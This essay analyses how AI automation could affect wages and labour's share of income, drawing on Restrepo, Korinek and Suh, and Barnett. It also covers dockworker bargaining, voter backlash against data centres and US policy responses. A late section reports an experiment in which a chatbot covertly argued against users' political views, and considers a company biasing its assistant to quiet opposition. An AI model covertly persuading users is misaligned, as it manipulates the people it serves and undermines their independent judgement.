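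Legal requirements for a human can last longer than technical limits, because a better machine doesn't remove them. American airlines must have two pilots on the flight deck however good the autopilot is. But a rule can require a person while leaving them little work. If a bank must have a person approve every loan, and AI cuts the time for each from 30 minutes to one, the bank needs a thirtieth of the staff to approve the same number of loans. Someone with a minute per loan will also mostly accept what the AI recommends. Such a rule slows automation only if it requires real human work, and it lasts only while the people it protects have enough political support to keep it.

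Slow reorganisation affects nearly every firm. Jones notes that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy. Early electric factories often just replaced the steam engine with one large motor, and they gained much more once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor. *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers* (Messer, 2026) argues that AI won't show up in productivity data until companies stop using it mainly to cut costs and start building new things with it. This delay keeps people in their jobs for a while, but it raises pay mainly for those who can carry out the reorganisation. The delay may be shorter for AI than it was for electricity, because AI can do some of the redesign, and new companies can organise around AI from the start and take customers from firms that are still adapting.

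## Restrepo's model: wages when computers can do all essential work

In Jones and Tonetti's model, weak links support wages only while some essential task still needs people. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, finds that once no essential task needs people, wages stay positive and can be higher than before automation, while labour's share of income tends to zero.

### When compute can do any job

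The model assumes that AI can do any job given enough compute, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. Compute here includes the energy needed for physical work. Restrepo includes jobs that seem to need a human touch. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, is available at any hour and knows its patient perfectly, and he doubts that people would insist on a human. If people still prefer a human to some degree, the model treats the job as requiring more compute.

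Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if output can't keep growing unless the amount of that work grows too or its price rises without limit. He suggests that growing food, producing energy, science and national security may be bottlenecks. Work is supplementary if output can grow forever while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays within bounds. This might include hospitality, crafts, design, customer support and the work of judges.

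AI eventually does some of the work in every bottleneck. This is compatible with comparative advantage, the principle that people should keep the work they are relatively best at, which Albrecht used against Citrini's scenario. A made-up economy of 100 people shows why. Each person can do one unit of farm work or one unit of nursing per day, and each basket of output takes one unit of each. AI needs 10 units of compute for a unit of farm work and 40 for a unit of nursing.

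People have a comparative advantage in nursing, so they do all of it while compute is scarce. But 100 nurses are enough for only 100 baskets, and AI can do the farm work for those with 1,000 units of compute. Any further compute would be wasted if it all went to farming, so its owners use some of it for nursing, alongside the people who still do that work. Restrepo points out that this has always been possible in trade theory, where a very large country that trades with a small one often makes both goods and thereby sets their relative price.

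### What a worker is worth in compute

Once AI does both kinds of work, a basket takes 50 units of compute, so each unit is worth a fiftieth of a basket. A human nurse saves 40 units and can therefore earn 0.8 baskets a day. No employer would pay more, because renting the compute would be cheaper. Output becomes a simple sum:

output = A × (compute + compute that workers save)

A is the output from one unit of compute, here 1/50. Adding a worker has the same effect as adding 40 units of compute, however much compute there already is.

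| What AI can do | Compute | Output | Daily wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 50 | 0.5 | 100% |
| Farm work | 5,000 | 100 | 1.0 | 100% |
| Both | 5,000 | 180 | 0.8 | 44% |
| Both | 50,000 | 1,080 | 0.8 | 7% |
| Both | 500,000 | 10,080 | 0.8 | 0.8% |

While AI can only farm, nursing limits output and nurses receive all the income. Their wage drops once AI can also nurse, but it stays higher than it was before AI. After that, more compute raises output but doesn't change the wage.

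Restrepo proves that total wages can't fall below those of an economy without AI, provided that people and compute are the only scarce resources. If wages did fall below that level, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI and produce more than they had been earning. In a competitive economy, someone would already have organised this.

Better algorithms don't necessarily lower the wage. If farm work and nursing both need a tenth as much compute, a nurse saves 4 units, but each unit produces ten times as much, so the wage stays at 0.8. If only nursing improves, needing 10 units of compute instead of 40, the wage falls to 0.5, its level without AI.

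Supplementary work can't provide rising wages either. If a designer cost more than the compute needed to replace her, firms would replace her. Restrepo thinks many such jobs may survive, but because they pay too little to justify using compute on them.

The paper's title refers to how this makes people less important to the economy. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working today. In the example with 50,000 units of compute, the same stoppage would reduce output by less than 4 percent. A strike would therefore achieve very little, even though wages are 60 percent higher than before AI.

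### How much compute it would take

In Restrepo's limit, the labour share can't exceed the share of human brains in total computing power:

maximum labour share = human compute ÷ (human compute + machine compute)

Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that all computers together can perform about 10^21. Four billion workers at 10^16 each come to 4 × 10^25, so the maximum starts above 99.99 percent. It falls to one half when computers match the workers' total, which requires compute to grow 40,000-fold, or about 15 doublings.

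The figure of 10^21 is already out of date. Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* that AI chips equivalent to about 16 million of Nvidia's H100s were operating at the end of 2025. By the conversion in EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware*, that is about 1.6 × 10^22 operations a second. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that newly added capacity was doubling every nine months. If the total grows at the same pace, the maximum reaches one half after these periods:

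| Operations per second per worker | Doublings from 10^21 | Doublings from the end of 2025 | Years from the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| 10^16 | 15 | 11 | 8.5 |
| 10^18 | 22 | 18 | 13 |

A thousandfold disagreement about the brain therefore changes the date by only about seven years. The maximum then falls from 50 percent to 3 percent over five more doublings, which would take less than four years.

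More efficient algorithms would shorten these times, because they reduce the compute needed to replace each worker. In *Discussion*, a published commentary on the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) report that better algorithms between 2014 and 2023 had the same effect as a 22,000-fold increase in the compute used to train language models, or roughly a tripling every year. If the compute needed to do a person's job also fell by two-thirds a year, the 8.5 years would shrink to about four. But gains in training language models may not carry over to other work, and Restrepo assumes that such gains eventually stop.

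These dates are not forecasts of the labour share, because the formula applies only once AI can do all essential work, and more chips alone won't achieve that. The brain estimates are also a rough substitute for how much compute an AI system needs to do a particular job. The calculation mainly shows that a shortage of compute is unlikely to protect the labour share for many decades if the current pace continues. Most income would then go to whoever owned the compute, and Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that five companies held 71 percent of it at the end of 2025.

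### How wages could collapse before full automation

The path to Restrepo's limit depends on whether compute or AI capability is scarce. If AI can do a job but compute is scarce, firms automate the job gradually as compute gets cheaper, and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful but AI can't yet do the job, firms replace people as soon as it can. Pay in that occupation can then drop suddenly, and it always drops when AI becomes able to do the last task those workers could move to, as happened with the nurses.

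*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) shows that the drop in wages can come much sooner. In the earlier example, machines were free and wages kept rising until the last task was automated. In this paper, the amount of capital is limited. As automation spreads, displaced workers crowd into fewer tasks, while the same capital has to cover more tasks.

One of their examples has ten units of capital for each unit of labour. Wages climb until machines can do about 83 percent of tasks and then fall by about 85 percent. By the time machines can do 91 percent of tasks, an extra worker is worth no more than an extra unit of capital. The remaining 9 percent of tasks still need people, but there are more than enough people to do them.

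Investment can prevent this if it keeps up with automation. Korinek and Suh simulate four cases:

| Pace of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Rise indefinitely, with output growing about 2 percent a year |
| All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
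| Many tasks quickly, but some never | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In the last case, wages recover once capital has grown enough to make labour scarce again, much as they did at the end of Engels' pause.

The wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model doesn't contradict Restrepo's proof that wages end up higher, because the two results use different baselines. After the collapse, wages equal what they would be with no automation at all. Workers today already benefit from machines that do much of the work, so their wages could fall a long way before reaching that level. Thompson and colleagues make the same objection, saying it is unclear whether workers would gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation. They also doubt that workers would still be paid what they add to output if the owners of AI gained overwhelming political power.

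Korinek and Suh also calculate what a government would do if its only goal were to make wages grow as fast as possible. In the 20-year case, the government leaves automation alone for 14 years and then slows it down, and wages keep growing instead of collapsing. The policy reduces output only slightly at first, but eventually the economy produces a small fraction of what it could have. A government would therefore face growing pressure to abandon the policy, both at home and from countries that hadn't adopted it.

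### Work that stays expensive to automate

Thompson and colleagues doubt that compute will keep growing as it has. Annual improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52 percent in 1994–2003 to 4 percent in 2015–2018. Improvement in specialised AI chips has held up better, but they face the same physical limits. Without further gains in efficiency, ten times the compute would cost ten times as much. According to an analysis they cite, people would remain cheaper than computer vision for decades in many tasks it can already do, even if its cost halved every year.

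Expensive compute would make it more likely that the economy follows the gradual path, on which total wages rise, but so far cost has done little to slow the growth of computing capacity. Epoch AI found that additions to capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, with no statistically significant sign of a further slowdown.

Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, changes the assumption about physical work. If machines can never do some essential physical task, labour keeps a fixed share of income forever, which is one half in his example. If the task can be automated but only with a great deal of compute, labour's share is protected only temporarily. When physical work needs ten million times as much compute as office work, and compute grows by 22 percent a year, labour's share falls to one half after about 12 years and to zero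 after about 92.

Those dates mean little, since the example has only about 500,000 workers and treats the world's computing capacity per second as if it were the capacity per year. They also depend heavily on the assumed growth rate. At 2.5-fold a year, the 92 years become 20. Permanent protection requires an essential job that a human body can do and no machine ever could, and it is hard to believe that ordinary physical work meets that condition.

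People might also keep the work of checking what AI does. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that as AI output becomes cheap, growth will depend on people's limited capacity to verify it and take responsibility for it. But they expect this capacity to shrink, because firms stop training the juniors who would have become experts, and today's experts turn their knowledge into training data for their replacements. Companies also have an incentive to skip the checks. Verification therefore gives people leverage only if someone, probably a government, requires it.

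### When wages might not pay for food

Restrepo's proof that total wages can't fall below their level without AI fails if AI and people compete for another scarce resource, such as land or energy. The zone without AI in his proof would need fields and electricity, and would have to outbid data centres for them.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, builds his argument on this. Suppose that 60 percent of income goes to labour, 30 percent to capital and 10 percent to land, and that these shares stay fixed. If the number of workers (people and AI together) and the amount of capital both double while land stays the same, output rises by only 87 percent, so each worker's wage falls by about 7 percent. After ten such doublings, the wage has halved, while output and the rent on land are each 512 times as large. Growing food takes land, so the amount of food a day's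 wage buys falls by far more than half.

In an economy with only human workers, wages can't stay below subsistence, because the population shrinks until wages recover. AI systems remove this floor because they can be kept running on wages that cover only their electricity and hardware. Comparative advantage doesn't restore it, because people's gains from trade could be too small to live on.

Better technology could outweigh the shortage of land. In the example, it would have to double output over the ten doublings. If each doubling took nine months, productivity would need to grow by nearly 10 percent a year. Barnett thinks technology could keep outweighing the shortage for many years. But he argues that it must eventually run into physical limits, since even 1 percent growth a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, more than the number of atoms in the observable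 universe.

He guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100. The argument about physical limits has little bearing on the next 20 years. Whether wages fall that far by then depends more on whether AI systems multiply faster than the factories, roads and railways they need to be productive, and AI could also help to build those. Korinek and Suh's version is less extreme but also fairly quick. When they add a fixed resource that receives 10 percent of income to their slowest case, wages peak after about 10 years and labour stops being scarce after 25.

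Restrepo answers that AI would help to expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it didn't, he argues, total income from wages and land would still be higher than before AI. That helps a farmer who owns her fields, but not one who rents them. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), whose authors run a company that aims to automate work, describes a future in which wages collapse while living standards rise sharply, because people also have income from investments and other sources. People without property would then depend on the state or charity to eat.

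### Goods valued because a person made them

Restrepo assumes that enough compute can make up for any preference for people. Thompson and colleagues object that this fails for sport, because audiences pay to see human struggle and achievement. If no amount of compute can substitute for a person, the cost of compute doesn't cap the wage. Wages for such work would then depend on how much people would spend on it.

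In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects that as AI makes ordinary goods cheap, people will have money left over and will spend a great deal on what he calls the relational sector, where the person providing the good or service is part of its value. He includes teachers, nurses, therapists, chefs, craftspeople and performers. One of his examples is Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake and is now hiring more baristas per store.

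History supports the general mechanism. About 40 percent of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2 percent do now, because people who could afford enough food spent their extra income on other things. Imas cites research by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, who attribute over three-quarters of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes and the rest to changing prices. Rich households today also spend a larger share of their budgets on relational goods. The top fifth of American households spend about 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth overall, but the ratio is much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

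Imas has also run experiments on why people want such goods. Participants offered roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that some other people, chosen at random, could not get it. In a second study, people bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of human-made art by 44 percent, but raised the value of AI-generated art by only 21 percent, apparently because buyers felt that AI art could always be reproduced.

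This is decent evidence that people value human involvement, but it doesn't show how much of their income they would spend on it. People could pay a 44 percent premium for a print and still spend very little on prints. The household data are also hard to interpret, since a rich family may pay for a private tutor mainly because no machine teaches as well yet.

In theory, even a mild preference for human-made goods could keep the labour share high. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay by the economist Philip Trammell, illustrates this with a consumer whose satisfaction is

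10 × (1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

K is the amount of machine-made goods and L the amount of human-made ones. Human-made goods can add at most a tenth as much as machine-made goods can. But if L stays at 1, labour's share of spending rises from 12 percent when K is 2 to 52 percent when K is 5 and 99 percent when K is 10. This happens because once people have nearly all the machine-made goods they want, the price of those goods falls faster than their quantity rises.

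Trammell doubts that this will happen, because people keep inventing new goods. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have used the same formula to predict that people would one day have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted and spend nearly all their income on singers. The share of income spent on singers is still close to zero, because people invented cars, phones and many other goods. Similarly, Coca-Cola Original's share of American soda sales has fallen from over half in 1940 to under a fifth, as competitors invented other drinks. AI would speed up this kind of invention.

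People's time is also limited. A concert takes up an evening, so better machine-made entertainment makes even a free concert less attractive. Things other than people will also stay scarce, such as beaches and minerals, and rival armies could absorb almost any amount of spending. The whole American arts, entertainment and recreation sector now accounts for 1.1 percent of the economy, and its wages account for less than 0.6 percent.

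Imas points to today's billionaires, who still spend heavily on handmade clothes, art and food. Trammell replied in the comments that someone with 40 times the average income in medieval England might have had an income similar to an ordinary American's today, but their spending would tell us little about the American's. Trammell seems right. The economist Joachim Hubmer found that richer Americans spend a larger share of their money on labour-intensive goods, yet the labour share fell as the country got richer because new technology created more uses for capital.

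Imas concedes that the labour share may fall, though he expects it to remain substantial. His evidence is more convincing about employment than about the labour share. The labour share would hold steady only if spending on human-made goods grew as fast as the whole economy, but people could stay employed with much slower growth in that spending. Suppose workers earn 50 out of an output of 100. If output grows to 1,000 and they earn 200 from work that customers want a person to do, everyone could have work and four times the income, but the labour share would fall from 50 to 20 percent. Education, care, hospitality and similar services already employ nearly 50 million Americans, though many of those jobs might disappear if machines became good enough at them.

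High employment of this kind would give workers less leverage than high employment does today. Most relational work is supplementary by Restrepo's definition, so the economy can keep growing without more of it. A general strike would close restaurants and cancel concerts, but power stations, farms and data centres would keep running. If most income went to the owners of capital, they would also be the main customers, so many workers' pay would depend on what a fairly small group enjoyed.

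## Dockworkers, voters and opposition to AI in the United States

A strike achieves little if the economy can run without the strikers. Dockworkers have much more power because so much trade passes through a few ports. In 1960 the West Coast dockworkers' union used this power to get money and guarantees in exchange for accepting machinery, and in 2024 the East Coast union used it to limit machinery. Voters who dislike AI can't close a port, but they far outnumber dockworkers.

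### The West Coast agreement of 1960

In the 1950s West Coast dockworkers enforced rules that kept more men at work than employers wanted. Keesling (1979), in *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends*, describes the main ones. A sling could carry at most 2,100 pounds, eight men usually worked in a ship's hold, and dockworkers often had to unpack and repack goods that arrived on pallets. The union's leaders decided to sell the rules while they still could, because trucks and trains were taking coastal cargo away from ships and they feared that the government would impose worse terms if they refused to change.

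The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) let employers change working methods, use labour-saving machines and stop hiring men they didn't need. In return, employers paid $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund for guaranteed weekly pay and other benefits, such as early retirement. The guarantee covered only fully registered men, and only hours lost to the new methods, not those lost to a fall in trade. If the fund ran short, the payments would shrink. If the union stopped work in breach of the deal, employers could hold back up to $13,650 a day.

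Keesling's figures show what followed. Cargo here means general cargo plus a fifth of dry bulk cargo, and the costs are not adjusted for inflation.

| | 1960 | 1966 | 1970 | 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours worked (millions) | 23.8 | 26.7 | 19.7 | 12.0 |
| Cargo (millions of tons) | 19.9 | 31.2 | 39.5 | 56.5 |
| Tons per hour | 0.84 | 1.17 | 2.01 | 4.70 |
| Labour cost per hour | $4.13 | $5.89 | $6.94 | $15.53 |
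| Labour cost per ton | $4.94 | $5.02 | $3.46 | $3.31 |

For the first six years trade grew faster than productivity, so hours rose and the guarantee can hardly have been needed. The 1966 contract dropped the guarantee and brought a large raise and $13,000 for older men who retired, but hours then fell by more than a quarter in four years. In 1971 the dockworkers struck for 134 days, with a long break after President Nixon obtained a court order, and won a new guarantee of 36 hours' pay a week. It was funded partly by what was in effect a small automation tax, a charge of a dollar a ton on containers packed or unpacked within 50 miles of a port.

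The men who stayed did well. The hourly cost of their labour rose by about 80 percent in real terms between 1960 and 1977, while consumer prices roughly doubled. But dockworkers' total earnings fell slightly after inflation, even though they moved nearly three times as much cargo. Keesling estimates that employers saved about $4.1 billion in labour over the period. Employers paid $62 million into the 1960 and 1966 funds. The union seems to have sold its rules cheaply, although higher wages should also count as part of the price, and containers would probably have arrived under any contract.

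FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, a local history page, describes the agreement as submission to a speed-up and says it divided the workforce into new ranks. The claim about division is consistent with the agreement's text, which promised nothing to men without full registration or to anyone who might have become a dockworker later. The agreement also lasted much longer than its guarantee. When the Los Angeles port was considering changes at its Pier 400 terminal, the Pacific Maritime Association (2019) cited the 1960 deal as a landmark in the coast's tradition of modernisation.

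### The East Coast strike of 2024

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) represents dockworkers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts. Before its latest contract, it said it would accept neither automation nor semi-automation, according to The Maritime Executive. In October 2024, about 45,000 of its members struck for three days. They returned to work after employers agreed to raise top hourly pay from $39 to $63 over six years, provided the two sides settled the dispute over automation by 15 January.

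They settled it a week before the deadline. Fortune (2025), citing a source close to the talks, reported that ports got more freedom to introduce new technology but had to hire new workers when they did, and that full automation was ruled out. Husch Blackwell (2025), a law firm, mentions a framework for semi-automated cranes that run on rails. Nearly 99 percent of voting members approved the contract, which lasts until 30 September 2030. The union's president said it provided full protection against automation. That overstates a deal that lets employers buy semi-automated cranes, though it may well be true of current members' jobs.

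A rule that requires hiring protects jobs better than it protects labour's share of the work. Suppose a terminal has 100 workers and handles 1,000 containers a day. New cranes let it handle 2,000, and the contract requires its operator to hire ten more people. Employment rises by 10 percent, but labour per container falls by 45 percent. If trade later stops growing, the operator will have more workers than it wants and a strong reason to demand different terms in 2030.

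Small groups at ports still have a lot of leverage. In November 2026, about 250 watchmen who control the terminal gates at Los Angeles and Long Beach were negotiating a new contract. They make up about 2 percent of the workers there. Their employers said a strike would disrupt terminals that handle more than half of the two ports' cargo (MarineLink, *Los Angeles, Long Beach Port Workers Extend Labor Negotiations*, 2026). That cargo includes equipment for AI data centres. As the deadline approached, over 110 trade associations called for a deal (Schuler, *More Than 110 Trade Groups Urge Deal as LA-Long Beach Port Strike*, 2026).

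Dockworkers' bargaining power is an example of a weak link. It depends on employers needing people at a particular chokepoint, and few office workers threatened by AI hold a comparable position.

### How robots affected votes

Workers who can't stop trade can still vote. In *Political machinery* (2018), Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen examined whether industrial robots affected the 2016 presidential election. They estimated each area's exposure to robots from its mix of industries. If a fifth of a town's workers made cars and carmakers added ten robots per thousand of their workers, that industry would add two robots per thousand workers to the town's estimate.

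Areas more exposed to robots moved further towards Donald Trump in 2016, compared with the Republican vote in 2012, even after the three researchers accounted for imports, immigration and the decline of manufacturing. They estimate that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton, making her president, if exposure to robots had not increased in the years just before the election.

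Trump won those states by only 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8 percentage points, so almost anything that moved one voter in a hundred could have changed the result. The larger worry is that robots went mostly to car-making regions in the Midwest, which differed from the rest of the country in many other ways. Researchers can control only for differences they know about and can measure.

In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (2021), Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig used data on individuals in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. To measure each person's exposure to robots, they estimated which jobs someone like that person would probably have had before robots spread, how easy those jobs were to automate and how quickly the person's country was adopting robots. They didn't use people's current jobs because a man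 who lost a factory job to a robot and now drives a van would look unaffected.

People more exposed to automation were more likely to support the radical right, even when the analysis controlled for nativism, cultural traditionalism and globalisation. An earlier version of the research also linked exposure to a weaker sense of being able to influence politics. But exposure was predicted from traits such as education and region, which affect voting in other ways. Together, the two studies make it likely that automation shifted some votes, though how many is much less certain.

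Neither set of votes did much to limit robots. In his first term, Trump put tariffs on steel, aluminium and Chinese goods and restricted immigration. Voters who had lost out to machines may have helped elect him, but his 2017 tax law subsidised robots and other new equipment by letting firms deduct the full cost immediately.

Some voters may have wanted the policies they got. In *Misattributed blame?*, the political scientist Nicole Wu used a 2016 national survey and found that American workers at higher risk of automation were more opposed to free trade and more in favour of restricting immigration. People can more easily get angry at foreign factories or immigrants than at a gradual change in production methods, and politicians were offering policies against trade and immigration. Even strong feedback from voters may not slow automation if they blame something else.

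### Opinion and elections in 2026

In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 percent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, while 8 percent said too slowly. A Quinnipiac poll from September, reported by Our World in Data, found that 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Neither poll shows how much people would give up to slow AI down, or whether the issue would affect their vote.

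The midterm elections of 3 November are better evidence. Democrats won control of Congress after a campaign in which television advertisements mentioning data centres cost more than $380 million, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). Of the 34 declared winners in the races for governor, 32 favoured stricter rules for data centres and 12 favoured bans or moratoriums. Wisconsin's new governor, David Crowley, had opposed a moratorium until his Republican opponent pressured him during the campaign.

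Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) adds that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it was published had records in favour of accelerating AI. This is weaker evidence of a backlash against AI than it seems, because congressional Republicans as a group lean that way on data centres and it was a bad year for Republicans. A more useful test would compare them with the Republicans who kept their seats. ABC News also reports that data centres weren't among the top issues for most voters.

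The opposition is mostly to data centres. People complained about electricity prices, water and tax breaks. In Texas, a Democrat won the race for agriculture commissioner after promising ranchers to fight data centres to protect their water. Limiting data centres could still slow the displacement of workers, since AI needs computing capacity. But voters who object to their electricity bills may be satisfied once someone else pays for the power.

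### Binding rules

New York has the strictest statewide limit. In July 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an order pausing new data centres that need more than 50 megawatts. The pause will last up to a year, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026) reports that legislators in 14 states have introduced limits, but most of the restrictions in force come from towns and counties. Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium, but the governor vetoed it.

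A rough calculation shows that local bans would have to spread very widely to slow AI much. Suppose the world's AI computing capacity doubles every nine months. If every country stopped building for a year and then resumed at the old growth rate, capacity would stay a year behind its previous path. If local bans instead permanently blocked a tenth of all new capacity, and none of it moved elsewhere, doubling would take a little over nine and a half months. In practice much of it would move, so the slowdown would be even smaller.

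Laws about jobs are weaker. Three states require some employers to disclose when AI contributes to mass layoffs (Giella 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). New York's rule is the oldest, and in its first year no employer's notice cited AI. Yet the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas counted 142,393 job cuts that employers across the country attributed to AI between January and November 2026, or 21 percent of all the cuts it recorded. Perhaps few of those cuts were in New York, or employers tell investors about AI more readily than they tell the state.

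California's version takes effect in July 2027 and applies when AI wholly or substantially causes the displacement. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes that the 60-day notice period and the penalties are unchanged. A companion law bars employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss someone. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that if such a decision rests mainly on an automated system, a person must corroborate it.

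An employer can obey all of these laws and still replace its whole staff with AI. Disclosure could make later action easier by showing voters what is happening. But a rule triggered by layoffs misses firms that stop hiring, which is how AI seems to have affected young workers so far.

### Bills and a lawsuit

Proposals in Congress go further, though most would help displaced workers rather than keep them in their jobs. Senator Ron Wyden wants to extend unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps (CBS News, *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*, 2026). Senator Mark Kelly would use taxes on technology companies to pay for an "AI Horizon Fund" (Roll Call, *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’*, 2026). A House bill led by Greg Casar would tax AI tokens and spend the money on jobs in construction, child care and elder care (Osmonbekov,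 *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026).

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali 2026) lists ten taxes on data centres and a separate group that employers would pay for automating work. But a small token tax, like the 3 percent levy that Amodei suggested, would raise money and change few decisions to replace people.

A bill from the Democrat Mark Warner and the Republican Josh Hawley would make companies report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department. A sponsor of the House version says it would also cover changes in hiring, which would fill the main gap in the state laws. The bill has support from both parties because it doesn't require anyone to act on what companies report.

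The most ambitious attempt is a lawsuit that Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed on 12 November 2026 against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings by the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity. A win would slow AI far more than any law passed so far, but it seems unlikely that a court would stop a whole industry under a statute about business practices.

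### What weakens the opposition

Rivalry is a large part of the problem. West Coast dockworkers gave up their rules partly because trucks and trains were taking their cargo, and states that restrict data centres face a similar threat. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, warns that these states could lose tax revenue and payments from technology companies. Countries worry about falling behind militarily as well as economically. The Trump administration called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, meaning the race against China. A country that slows down alone bears all the disadvantages of doing so, while its workers still have to compete with goods and services that AI produces abroad.

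Any government that wants AI can currently argue that restraint would mean surrendering to China. A treaty could remove this excuse, and the United States and China might each prefer a joint slowdown to a race, but each would have to believe that the other was complying.

Governments also have their own reasons to want AI. It has supported share prices and could bring tax revenue, new weapons and cheaper administration. Trump wrote in August that communities should reject data centres only if they want to end up "backwards and poor". In December 2025 he had ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force that would challenge state AI laws in court. Until January 2029 he can veto bills the new Congress passes, so federal limits on AI before then would need his consent or two-thirds majorities in both chambers.

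AI industry money was less effective in 2026 than Kulveit and colleagues' account of corporate lobbying would suggest. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that well-funded groups in favour of faster AI struggled to turn their spending into victories. Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina received $4.5 million of AI money and lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the state's two main workplace bills, but the governor signed both.

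This counts against the pessimists' view, but money tends to matter most when the public isn't watching, for instance when officials write the definition of an automated job. The companies would probably do better there than they did in televised campaigns.

The opponents also want different things. Ranchers want water, households want cheaper electricity, unions want jobs and the nonprofits in San Francisco want to prevent a catastrophe. A company can meet the first two demands by building its own power station and recycling its water, and would then face a smaller coalition. Two days after the election, OpenAI published new commitments to the places where it builds data centres. Workers are divided too, because electricians and builders earn good money constructing the data centres that other workers fear.

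Above all, displaced workers can't strike, because they have no labour left to withhold. The 1971 dock strike worked because shipping still depended on the remaining dockworkers. The New Republic's *Who Should Own the Robots?* argues that AI eliminates office jobs before the people in them come to see themselves as workers with shared interests, and notes that technology workers in particular have rarely joined unions. Office workers could organise now, while employers still depend on them, but those whose jobs look safe have little reason to take the risk.

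### Could AI talk people out of resisting?

Opposition might also fade because AI changes people's minds. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

Persuasion that people don't notice seems much weaker than open persuasion. In November Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla published an experiment with 3,160 people, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. A chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks opinions had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot was openly persuasive.

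So an AI company probably couldn't eliminate public hostility by giving its assistant a slight bias, at least with the methods in this experiment. A one-point shift could matter, since less than one point decided each of the three crucial states in 2016, but changing someone's opinion about one policy is much easier than changing their vote. Open persuasion is the greater danger, but it requires people to sit through the conversation, and unions and opponents of data centres can use the same tools. The advantage would go to whoever could reach more people, or to a company or government able to stop its opponents from using the best models.

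### Would voters respond in time?

The case for optimism is that politicians react quickly once harm is visible and affects enough voters. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, although the industry wanted the ban. Sixteen months later, 12 incoming governors supported stopping data centres altogether. When the pandemic closed much of the economy in March 2020, Congress passed a relief package of about $2 trillion within weeks. If AI put a fifth of voters out of work, a party that ignored them would lose, and relatives who feared losing their own jobs next would support them.

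This opposition is a good reason to expect some response. People in a democracy don't need a job to vote, so feedback from voters could outlast their leverage at work, which makes it the most promising of the feedbacks.

It is unclear how voters would respond and when. Higher electricity bills affect everyone in a region and have an obvious cause, but a graduate who never gets a first job can't show that software was the reason. Most voters are older and already have jobs, pensions or houses. By the time a majority suffers directly, firms may have reorganised around AI so thoroughly that going back would cut output. Pandemic relief in 2020 also suggests that the easiest response would be to send people money, which would leave them dependent on future votes to keep the payments going.

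Two coming events could show whether the opposition is only delaying AI or has gained lasting control over it. New York's pause should end by July 2027. If the state then approves the waiting projects in return for payments towards the grid, the pause will have been mostly a negotiation over price. Permanent limits would be a sign of control if enough other states copied them to slow the growth of total capacity. The ILA's contract expires in 2030, when semi-automated cranes will be cheaper and employers will know how well they work. If the union then kept its ban on full automation without accepting fewer jobs in exchange, that would be strong evidence of lasting control.

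Laws that require people to do real work would be a harder test. Legislators can easily support requiring a human reviewer while the reviewer is about as good as the software and costs little more. Lasting control would mean keeping that requirement after it had become expensive, despite opposition from companies that could afford to campaign for years. A major concession to people whom employers had already replaced and no longer needed would be even stronger evidence. American dockworkers won theirs while employers still needed them to unload ships.

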